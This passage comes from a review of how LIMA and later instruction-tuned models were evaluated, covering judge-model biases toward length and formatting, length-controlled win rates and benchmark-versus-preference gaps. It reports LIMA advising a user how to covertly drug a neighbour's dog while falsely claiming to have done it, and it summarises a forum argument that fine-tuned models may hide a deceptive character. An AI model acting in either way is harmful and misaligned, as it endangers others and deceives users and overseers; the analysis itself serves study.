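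GPT-4 and the human judges had high agreement on single pairs, but their overall margins differed considerably. LIMA's lead over text-davinci-003 was 9 points with human judges and 31 with GPT-4 (interval 22 to 40), and its lead over Alpaca 65B rose from 27 points to 47. LIMA did worse against the three stronger assistants with GPT-4 as judge, and its deficit to Claude widened from 30 points to 49. Zhou and colleagues say that GPT-4 "largely exhibits the same trends", which is fair as a description of who won but not of the margins.

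An agreement score doesn't show such shifts because it doesn't record the direction of the disagreements. Suppose that GPT-4 and the workers agreed on 78% of the text-davinci-003 pairs. If the disagreements were evenly balanced, LIMA's lead would stay the same. If GPT-4 sided with LIMA in three-quarters of them, the lead would grow by the observed 22 points. A reader who saw only GPT-4's judgments would think that LIMA had easily beaten an RLHF-trained assistant, whereas the workers' choices leave it unclear whether LIMA was ahead at all. One possible cause of the gap is a judge model's bias towards length and style.

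### What differed besides the demonstrations

Of the five assistants, only Alpaca 65B shares both LIMA's base model, LLaMA 65B, and its training method. LIMA's lead over Alpaca is the clearest result in the test. Annotators preferred the model trained on 1,000 chosen demonstrations to the one trained on 52,000 machine-written ones. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the demonstrations was responsible. Length could account for some of the gap, because the filters on LIMA's training data removed short answers, while Alpaca's answers tend to be short. The comparison also doesn't directly test RLHF, since neither model had RLHF training.

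To measure what RLHF adds, the team would have needed an RLHF version of LLaMA 65B, ideally one that started from LIMA itself, but they did not train one. The RLHF-trained assistants in the test had different base models and different data. The results for OpenAI's two assistants show how much these other differences can matter. Both had RLHF, yet LIMA led text-davinci-003 by 9 points and trailed GPT-4 by 39.

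The near-tie with text-davinci-003 supports the narrower conclusion that a developer with a base model as strong as LLaMA 65B could roughly match that assistant on prompts like these without collecting preference data. RLHF might still greatly improve the same base model. LIMA's losses to Claude and GPT-4 do not show that RLHF is needed, because those assistants may have won due to better pretraining.

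The choice of prompts could have helped LIMA. The team members who wrote 200 of its 1,000 training prompts, and the 50 prompts used to pick its checkpoint, had been in contact with the colleagues who wrote most of the test prompts. Of 50 random test prompts the researchers examined, 43 had a training example with a somewhat related format, such as a request for advice or a letter. But Zhou and colleagues point out that some of the rivals were highly tuned products whose training may have involved millions of real user prompts. The test can't show how far these two advantages offset each other.

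The workers also judged how well an answer met their needs, which depends only partly on whether it was correct. A confident answer with a mistake can win if the worker misses the mistake. The paper included no objective benchmarks that could reveal this problem, so later researchers had to measure the accuracy of models tuned on LIMA's demonstrations.

The names in the table refer to particular versions. "Claude" is a model with 52 billion parameters, and "Bard" is a Google product built on PaLM. The percentages compare LIMA with the assistants of April 2023, so they don't show how a model tuned on 1,000 demonstrations would compare with current assistants.

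### Fifty answers graded without a rival

Because the rival assistants were so strong, Zhou and colleagues also graded LIMA's answers without comparing them to the rivals' answers. For 50 random test prompts, they marked each answer as a failure if it did not meet the prompt's requirements, a pass if it did, and excellent if it was better than a pass. Half of the answers were excellent, 38% passed and 12% failed. The failures had no obvious pattern.

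With six failures in 50, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. The researchers graded the answers themselves, knew they were LIMA's, and did not grade any other assistant the same way. The same graders might have rated 60% or 90% of GPT-4's answers excellent, so a reader cannot tell whether LIMA's 50% was a good result for April 2023.

The grading is more useful for judging how well LIMA handles kinds of request that its demonstrations did not cover. Seven of the 50 prompts had no related training example, and the team added 13 more like them. Of the 20 answers, 45% were excellent, 35% passed and 20% failed. One prompt asked for a stand-up routine mocking a Californian power company in the style of the comedian George Carlin, and LIMA wrote one. When asked to order a pizza, it offered a link to the restaurant's website, explained how to order there and said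 it could not place the order itself.

This fits the hypothesis, since LIMA must have learned about Carlin's style outside the 1,000 demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. Four failures in 20 are consistent with a true failure rate between roughly 8% and 42%, so LIMA could be about as reliable on unfamiliar requests as on familiar ones, or much less reliable.

### Thirty sensitive prompts

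The test set included 30 potentially sensitive prompts, and LIMA had only 13 training examples of how to handle such requests. The team judged 24 of its answers (80%) safe, including six of the ten to prompts with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address. It told a user who wanted to break up a colleague's relationship that this would be unethical, and gave advice on moving on.

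LIMA did worse when the user left the bad intent unstated. In the paper's example, a user is tired of a neighbour's barking dog and plans to slip something into its food that will "look natural". LIMA recommended an antihistamine, listed the forms it comes in and began to explain how to give it. It also claimed to have used the drug on dogs before, as a person on a forum might. Both the information and the forum style presumably came from pretraining. If the hypothesis is right, the 1,000 demonstrations did not fully teach LIMA which format to use.

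*MetaAI* criticises the team for not running the same safety test on the rivals. The comparison would have been easier than the post suggests, because the 30 prompts belong to the set of 300 that each rival had already answered for the preference test. Only the safety grading was missing. Without it, LIMA's 80% can't be compared with the rivals' results, though four unsafe answers to ten malicious requests would be a poor result for a public product regardless of how the others did.

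The preference test may have rewarded unsafe answers. Workers were instructed to choose the answer that best satisfied the needs of the person asking, and a dose would satisfy someone who wants to drug a dog better than a refusal would. Sensitive prompts made up a tenth of the set, so a rival that refused more often than LIMA could have lost some comparisons for that reason. Zhou and colleagues do not report the preference results for these prompts separately.

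### The LessWrong critique and the replies

Besides complaining about ties and missing comparisons, the forum post's author argues that human preference is a poor proxy for what users care about, such as whether an assistant can pass a law exam or write code that meets a specification. One commenter replied that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks because test questions may have leaked into training data. Some benchmarks also contain wrong or useless questions because their makers relied on crowd workers to write them. Others keep only the questions that earlier models got wrong, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

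The reply is a good reason to distrust any single benchmark, but not to skip benchmarks altogether. Preference tests and benchmarks fail in different ways, so using both would have been more convincing. Another commenter objected that general-knowledge tests measure capability, and that alignment training is very unlikely to raise those scores. That objection is fair for a safety evaluation, but weaker for a test of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which predicts that the scores will not change.

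The commenter who defended human evaluation also thought the post was too harsh about the GPT-4 comparison. The commenter argued that GPT-4 was the best model available, and so much harder to compete with than models trained on a similar amount of computation. This is a reasonable defence of LIMA as an assistant. Winning 18% of comparisons against GPT-4 and tying another 25% was a respectable result for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations. However, this does not show what made the difference between the two assistants, because they also had different base models.

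According to the post, developers designed RLHF to make a model less likely to produce something harmful, abusive or false, not to win preference tests. On this view, an assistant that gives slightly better answers 90% of the time and abuses the user the other 10% could win the LIMA test while being the worse assistant. The example is sound, but the account of RLHF is too narrow. InstructGPT's reward model learned from contractors' rankings, so the training did aim at people's preferences, which makes a preference test a fair but incomplete test of RLHF.

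The author also doubts that the team could judge LIMA's safety with prompts they had mostly written themselves, and cites security expert Bruce Schneier's rule that anyone can invent a code they cannot break themselves. Prompts from outsiders who were trying to make LIMA misbehave would have been a harder test. The team's admission about adversarial prompts partly supports this doubt.

The post's last argument is theoretical, and its author presents it as a personal opinion without an experiment. A base model has learned from text by all sorts of people, including deceptive ones who behave well until they have a reason not to. A small set of good demonstrations is consistent with both an honest character and a deceptive one who doesn't yet have that reason. Supervised fine-tuning therefore cannot rule out the deceptive character, but RLHF could in theory, because it stops the model from being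 purely a predictor of text. A commenter called this a non sequitur, because the hypothesis is about where a model's knowledge comes from and does not say that bad responses will be eliminated.

Much of this dispute depends on how reliable an "aligned" assistant has to be. Another commenter contrasted a model that gives good answers 99.7% of the time with one that people can be 99.7% sure will never give a dangerous answer, no matter who asks or how hard they try to get one. A preference test can only provide evidence about the first kind of claim, and a small test gives only a rough estimate. Even if LIMA had answered all 300 prompts without failing, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still have been as high as 1%.

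## How answer length and style move win rates

LIMA's lead over text-davinci-003 was much larger when GPT-4 judged the answers than when crowd workers did, perhaps because judge models rate long and heavily formatted answers more highly. If so, an assistant could raise its win rate by writing longer answers that are no better. Researchers have since measured the effect and built preference tests that try to correct for it.

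### The 1,000 longest Alpaca responses

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) replaced careful curation with a crude rule, choosing the 1,000 demonstrations with the longest responses from Alpaca's 52,000. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a later Meta base model, on this set. For comparison, they tuned the same base model on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations, on all of Alpaca, and on 1,000 Alpaca demonstrations chosen by the AlpaGasus method, which uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade every demonstration from 1 to 5 and keeps only the highest-graded ones.

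GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 judged the answers to 1,030 prompts from five test sets, including LIMA's 300. Each model compared every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The table gives results for the model tuned on the longest responses.

| Rival training set | GPT-4 as judge: wins | Tie | Loses | PaLM 2 as judge: wins | Tie | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% | 47.0% | 26.9% | 26.1% |
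| AlpaGasus selection | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 20.8% | 7.3% |
| All of Alpaca | 72.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% | 78.1% | 15.2% | 6.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had graded most of the longest responses 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have excluded those, yet two other models preferred the assistant trained on the longest responses. This result weakens the case that LIMA's hand-picking was necessary, at least for this base model. The longest responses also beat LIMA's data on Mistral-7B, by 44% to 34% with GPT-4 as judge. On the larger Llama-2-13B, however, LIMA's data won by 44% to 36%, and it also won with PaLM 2 as judge.

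The training sets rank differently on the objective benchmarks. The average below covers four tests: MMLU, ARC (school science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Winogrande (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun).

| Llama-2-7B tuned on | Average (% correct) | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 53.1 | 46.6 | 39.0 |
| All of Alpaca | 53.3 | 47.0 | 40.3 |
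| AlpaGasus selection | 54.4 | 46.9 | 41.8 |
| 1,000 longest responses | 54.1 | 45.7 | 44.2 |
| LIMA | 55.9 | 46.7 | 48.5 |

The model trained on LIMA's data scored higher here, although the judges preferred the other model's answers. Every training set changed the MMLU score by less than a point, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts for a test of knowledge. Zhao and colleagues left out two of the usual tests. They dropped HellaSwag because it shares several wikiHow articles with LIMA's training set, and a set of maths problems because all the models did too badly on it to compare.

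### How much of the lead is length

Zhao and colleagues ran several checks on whether judges were simply rewarding longer answers, and they consider the evidence conclusive that length bias does not explain their results. The answer lengths support this for the comparison with LIMA. LIMA's demonstrations are about twice as long as the longest Alpaca ones, but the two Llama-2-7B models wrote answers of similar length, averaging 212 tokens for the LIMA-tuned model and 225 for the one tuned on the longest Alpaca responses. That 6% difference is unlikely to explain the latter's 18-point lead. With Mistral-7B, the model tuned on the longest responses won despite writing shorter answers than the LIMA-tuned model.

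The case is weaker for the other two training sets, whose models wrote answers less than half as long. The team first stopped those models from ending an answer before the 150th token. The model tuned on the longest responses still won easily, but this is a poor test because a model forced to continue past its natural ending will probably add padding.

A fairer check used Mistral-7B and varied answer length through instructions, such as asking for a set number of paragraphs. GPT-4 judged the answers in both columns.

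| Rival training set | Lead at natural lengths | Lead at similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 69 points | 33 points |
| AlpaGasus selection | 53 points | 13 points |

Both leads survive, as the team says, but the first shrinks by half and the second by three-quarters. Some of that drop may be a side effect of the instructions. In the AlpaGasus comparison, the model tuned on the longest responses had to answer "in as few words as possible", which may have hurt its answers in other ways. Still, length seems to account for much of the advantage over training sets with short responses, and probably for some of LIMA's lead over Alpaca 65B.

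Volunteers also preferred the model tuned on the longest responses to the model tuned on all of Alpaca, choosing it in 71% of 425 judgments on 100 prompts. The team had asked them to ignore length and an engaging tone, but such instructions may not fully work. The human study did not include the LIMA-tuned model.

In a further experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo criticised and rewrote each of the 1,000 longest responses, using a prompt that suggested adjusting the level of detail or adding bullet points. The average length changed little, from 257 to 244 tokens. Llama-2-7B tuned on the rewritten responses beat the LIMA-tuned model by 61% to 20%, and this time the result also held for Llama-2-13B. The rewriting may have improved the content as well as the layout, since the benchmark average rose to 56.4.

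### AlpacaEval and its length-controlled version

AlpacaEval is an automatic preference test with 805 prompts, chosen to represent what people asked a public demo of Alpaca. The tested model answers each prompt, and a judge model based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that this answer is better than one from a fixed reference system, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the reference system scores 50% by definition.

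A model can raise its score just by being told to write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, instructed GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible, and compared its answers with its own ordinary ones. Its win rate was 22.9% with the first instruction and 64.3% with the second. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

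$$P(m \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the reference system and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the reward-model formula.

- The **model term** is how much better or worse the tested model is overall, once the other two terms have accounted for their share.
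- The **length term** starts from the difference between the two answers' lengths, $L_m - L_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so that extra length matters less and less. The coefficient $\phi$, fitted separately for each model, sets how strongly length affects the judge's choice.
- The **prompt term** allows for some prompts being harder for the reference system than others. The difficulty $\gamma_x$ of prompt $x$ comes from a joint fit to all the models on the leaderboard, and $\psi$ describes how a particular model responds to it.

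The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction when the length difference is set to zero, which removes the length term because tanh(0) is 0. It estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model if its answers had been as long as the reference system's. The calculation uses the existing answers and judgments.

In an example with invented numbers, a model with $\phi$ = 1 answers two prompts. Its first answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer, and its second is the same length as the reference.

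| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.60 | −0.60 | |
| Length term | +0.76 | 0 | |
| Prompt term | +0.10 | −0.20 | |
| Predicted probability with all three terms | 56.5% | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| Predicted probability without the length term | 37.8% | 31.0% | 34.4% |

The model looks nearly equal to the reference system at 43.8%, but about nine points of that come from one long answer.

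With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the two instructions. The ranking of 38 models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order, though the evidence for this improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also prefer long answers, so the closer match probably means that the judge model's bias toward them was stronger than the voters'.

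The method is less reliable when a model's answers are nearly always much longer than the reference system's, because the regression has few answers of equal length to learn from and has to extrapolate. A developer could also inflate a model's score by cutting bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to their brevity. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers and raised its score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the gain, but the score was still 12.2%.

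### Length as a carrier of information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges mostly reward what the extra words in longer answers contain, whereas controlling for length assumes that length is a distraction. They split answer quality into two parts. *Desirability* covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

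One study changed GPT-4's instructions to test two proposed parts of answer quality, which were whether an answer is logical, unbiased and non-toxic, and how much information it carries. Illogical, biased or toxic answers lost heavily to GPT-4's ordinary answers even when they carried a similar amount of information. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones. The most informative test pasted each ordinary answer three times in a row, which tripled the length without adding information. The win rate fell below 50%, so the judge was not rewarding length alone. The experiments show that each part matters, but not that quality is the sum of the two, which remains an assumption.

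Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare GPT-4's answers under different instructions with its ordinary answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People's win rate | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw scores are much closer to people's choices than the length-controlled ones, but the researchers go too far in concluding that the correction is unreliable. The controlled score estimates the win rate if the answers were equally long, while the people in this study saw answers of unequal length and clearly liked the longer ones. Dubois and colleagues also compared many different models, where correcting for length can improve the ranking, whereas this study changed the instructions to a single model. Its results do show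 that a length-controlled win rate should not be read as the share of users who would prefer an assistant.

Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares answers that are actually similar in length. It has five sets of reference answers, ranging from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and uses the set closest in length to the tested model's answer. On the same three kinds of answer, the judge model's win rates were within about one percentage point of those from human judges. But the reference answers may differ in quality as well as length, because GPT-4 had to write each one to a word limit.

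### Formatting, order and self-preference

Features other than length can also sway a judge model. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured several of them using pairs of answers built so that a fair judge would call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer with the feature, minus the share in which it picks the other. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the judge always picks the answer with the feature.

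Soumik measured style bias by giving the judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a markup for headings, bold text and lists. To measure length bias, Soumik gave them an answer and a padded version of it.

| Judge model | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
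| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04. Style bias was far larger for most of the judges. It was strongest on maths and factual questions and weakest on creative writing. Length bias varied more, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer.

Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so preferring them isn't necessarily a bias. To check, two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judge models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough, since one of the two people was Soumik and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

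Soumik's position result also needs care because the test used two identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. Order mattered more with real pairs of answers. When GPT-4o judged 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie, its ties rose from 4% to 21%. Order can therefore change the verdict in many close comparisons without favouring the first answer overall.

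The study compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain baseline prompt. The most successful had the judge reason step by step, give scores on five criteria, and judge each pair in both orders. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced style bias most consistently, but only from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. No method reduced length bias across all the judges. The results come from 2025 models and 50 pairs per bias, so the ranking of biases may not hold for newer judges.

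*Self-preference* is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers. It is hard to isolate because those answers may actually be better. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same systems against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% when it judged itself. But Mistral Large also gave the other systems higher win rates, and still ranked Claude 3 Opus above itself. Changing the judge altered the win rates considerably but not the order of the five systems.

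### Preference tests in use in 2026

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is still the best-known human preference test, and it was adding new models to its text ranking in October 2026. Its scores come from a regression that estimates each model's strength from users' votes. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, published a version with "style control" in August 2024. This version adds four features to the regression: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*).

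The length feature is the difference in token count between the two answers, divided by their total length. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. Length had the largest effect. With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

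Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is an observational method. A worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and the regression can't separate the effects of length and quality on the resulting win. Style control could therefore penalise a model for useful detail.

The site's operators extended this approach with a similar control for emotional tone, introduced while the site was called LMArena. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two further corrections from May 2026, for votes collected partway through a user's ordinary chat. They adjust for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. In June 2026 Arena also launched a ranking of models that carry out longer tasks, based on both votes and users' behaviour, such as file downloads and retries.

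Other tests use similar corrections. For example, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on users' choices that adjusts for response length, Markdown and loading time. Such adjustments make today's rankings hard to compare with LIMA's preference test, which didn't adjust for any of these.

### Which assistant the biases help

Length bias favours whichever assistant writes longer answers, which can be the preference-trained assistant rather than the one tuned on a small set, because preference training tends to lengthen answers. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2, an assistant made with supervised fine-tuning, with a version trained further by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO made the answers 39% to 45% longer.

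| Size of Tülu 2 | Gain from DPO on AlpacaEval | Gain with references of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Most of the benefit of DPO remains when the lengths match, but the ordinary test overstates it. Reward models may cause some of the lengthening. The same study used ten reward models to score GPT-4's answers, and the average score was 1.2 for concise answers, 3.2 for ordinary ones and 4.1 for detailed ones. An assistant trained with RLHF to score well on such a model may therefore learn to write more. When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control, the open models that fell furthest in the rankings were mostly ones trained with RLHF or similar methods.

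A judge's preference for longer answers therefore helps different models in different comparisons. It probably helped LIMA against text-davinci-003, whose answers tended to be short. Between two assistants built on the same base model, it would more often help the one with preference training. Zhao and colleagues give AlpacaEval results, without length control, for several assistants built on Llama-2-7B. Meta's Llama-2-Chat, trained with 27,000 demonstrations and about three million preference pairs, scored 5.0%. The LIMA-tuned model scored 2.7% with answers 8% shorter, so length could explain only a little of its deficit.

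The model tuned on the 1,000 rewritten responses had a win rate of 6.0%, one point above Llama-2-Chat. With 805 prompts, that gap could be sampling error. The model's answers were also 17% longer, which may have raised its win rate. Its demonstrations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an RLHF-trained model, so, like Alpaca, it may have gained some of the benefit of RLHF indirectly.

Style bias works like length bias and favors whichever assistant uses more headings and lists. LIMA's training data kept the lists in its Stack Exchange answers, and many commercial assistants also format heavily. Position bias doesn't consistently favor either assistant if the order is random, as it was in LIMA's test.

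When GPT-4 is the judge, self-preference could lead it to favor an OpenAI assistant, and perhaps also a model tuned on OpenAI's outputs, over one tuned on human writing. LIMA's results show little sign of this, since switching from human judges to GPT-4 widened Claude's lead over LIMA by more than it widened GPT-4's lead.

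## When preferred answers are less accurate

Length and style can sway judges between two answers of about equal quality. They do more harm if they lead judges to prefer wrong answers to right ones. Two studies checked for this by evaluating their models with both a preference test and objective benchmarks. One tuned models on ChatGPT's outputs, and the other tuned a newer base model on LIMA's demonstrations.

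### Models tuned on ChatGPT's outputs

By spring 2023 many developers were tuning open base models on the outputs of commercial assistants, as the Alpaca team had done. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of ChatGPT's ability models gain this way. They tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion). Their main training set, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The largest training run used 150 million tokens, 200 times as many as in LIMA's demonstrations.

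In the preference test, 71 crowd workers compared the imitation models' outputs with ChatGPT's in a blind test on 255 prompts. Three workers judged each prompt, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers write that the quality surprised them at first. They had left out coding prompts because crowd workers can't review code reliably, so the test lacked one kind of request that easily exposes a weak model.

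On benchmarks, however, models tuned on ShareGPT-Mix did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. The benchmarks were MMLU, HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (factual questions about people, places and works in Wikipedia). The team also made a narrow training set by having ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on Natural Questions.

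| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions | LLaMA-13B on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

Answer format may explain some of these differences. Natural Questions counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, so a correct name inside a conversational sentence can score zero. The 6,000 narrow examples taught the models to reply in a few words, while the shared conversations taught them to give longer replies. Gudibande and colleagues likewise attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. LLaMA-7B's drop from 17 to 10 may therefore overstate how much factual knowledge it lost.

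As the imitation training set grew, ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4 stayed roughly flat, and benchmark scores stagnated or fell. A larger base model raised both the ratings and the scores. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the smaller LLaMA by three to five points under every treatment. The researchers conclude that developers of open models would gain most from better base models. They use size as a stand-in for quality, but their comparison includes GPT-2, which differs from LLaMA in more than size.

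The finding about data does not hold for every imitation model. When Zheng and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on their full set of shared ChatGPT conversations, its MMLU score rose by twelve points. They used more than twice as many tokens as the other study and a different training recipe, and neither study shows which difference mattered.

### Why the crowd workers were impressed

Gudibande and colleagues say the gap between ratings and benchmarks arose because the imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. In one example, a user asks how actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, improves on REINFORCE, an older method. ChatGPT and the imitation model both open with an overview, list the differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the researchers mark the imitation model's as completely inaccurate.

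The study also measured how closely the models matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. An authoritative tone took less training data. GPT-4 found it in 57% of the base model's outputs and 99% of those from the model trained on 20 million tokens. Even 20 million tokens is about 27 times the size of LIMA's training set, so copying ChatGPT's layout closely took far more text than LIMA needed to adopt a helpful style of its own.

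The preference test used open-ended prompts and the benchmarks used other questions, so the study doesn't show directly that a worker chose a wrong answer over a right one. An imitation model could in principle have been as accurate as ChatGPT on the prompts the workers saw. The researchers also note that ChatGPT may have seen benchmark questions in training, which would exaggerate its lead. They add that they tried only supervised fine-tuning on data that was easy to collect, and that using ChatGPT to provide feedback for reinforcement learning might have worked better.

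Gudibande and colleagues agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that fine-tuning mostly helps the model draw on them. But crowd workers in their study gave high ratings to models that were well behind ChatGPT on every benchmark, so LIMA's results in a preference test are weak evidence about its knowledge.

### LIMA's demonstrations against 1,000 task examples

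In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, researchers at Scale AI and the Georgia Institute of Technology ran both kinds of test on the same questions. They tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and others on 1,000 examples of a single task, either GSM8K's grade-school maths problems or SubQA's multi-step questions. One SubQA question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model has to identify Shirley Temple and then recall that she was Chief of Protocol.

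GPT-4o compared the answers of the LIMA-tuned and task-tuned models, using the instructions Zhou and colleagues had given their judges.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA-tuned | Accuracy, task-tuned | GPT-4o prefers LIMA-tuned | GPT-4o prefers task-tuned | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

The preferred answers are also more accurate on SubQA, though its test set has only 100 questions. On the maths problems, the preferred answers are less accurate. The maths preferences add up to 98.8%, and the researchers don't explain the missing 1.2%. GPT-4o may have given some verdicts in an unusable form, but the gap is too small to affect the result.

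GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer from the LIMA-tuned model to a right one from the task-tuned model on at least 16% of the problems, provided the accuracy scores are correct and describe the same answers that GPT-4o compared. The task-tuned model's accuracy was 31.8 percentage points higher, so it must have been the only one to get the answer right on at least 31.8% of the problems. GPT-4o chose something other than the LIMA-tuned answer, or gave no recorded verdict, on only 15.6%. It therefore preferred the wrong answer on at least half of the problems that only the task-tuned model solved, so its preference for the less accurate model was not limited to problems where both models were right or both were wrong.

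### What GPT-4o was asked to compare

On GSM8K, the task-tuned model had learned to write a sub-question, two asterisks and a line of arithmetic, repeating this as needed before ending with four hash marks and a number. The LIMA-tuned model had learned to explain things like a helpful forum post. The SubQA examples, by contrast, introduce a step-by-step answer and end with a plain statement of the result. That could be why GPT-4o's preferences followed accuracy on SubQA and not on GSM8K, but the researchers did not test this by rewriting the answers in a common style.

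LIMA's instructions were also to choose the answer that best met the user's needs, with no mention of correctness. By contrast, *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) includes a judge prompt that makes correctness the only criterion and excludes clarity, style and elegance unless they affect correctness. Running the same GSM8K pairs with that prompt would show whether GPT-4o missed the errors or gave them too little weight.

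*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as judges on pairs of answers to difficult questions, one correct and one incorrect. GPT-4o had written both answers, which kept their style similar. On the 56 mathematics pairs, mostly competition problems, GPT-4o picked the correct answer 66% of the time when it only named a preference, and 75% when it first worked out its own answer. GSM8K problems are much easier, so GPT-4o could probably have caught many of the wrong answers to them. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should check first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass.

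The wording of the instructions is only a partial excuse, though. Someone who asks how many clips Natalia sold in April and May usually needs the right number, so a friendly explanation of a wrong answer doesn't help them.

### Accuracy as the number of examples grows

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* also asks whether 1,000 task examples are enough. The researchers tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping when a training set ran out. They then fitted a power law to the results:

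$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the accuracy in per cent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and task. Using ten times as many examples multiplies the accuracy by $10^{1/b}$ at any point on the curve, so a larger $b$ means a flatter curve. The values below follow from the published constants for Llama-3-8B. Conifer and Dolly are training sets for following instructions, which the researchers tested on IFEval, a benchmark of explicit constraints.

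| Task | $b$ | Fitted accuracy, 100 examples | Fitted accuracy, 1,000 examples | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 7.66 | 36% | 48% | × 1.35 |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 7.77 | 21% | 28% | × 1.34 |
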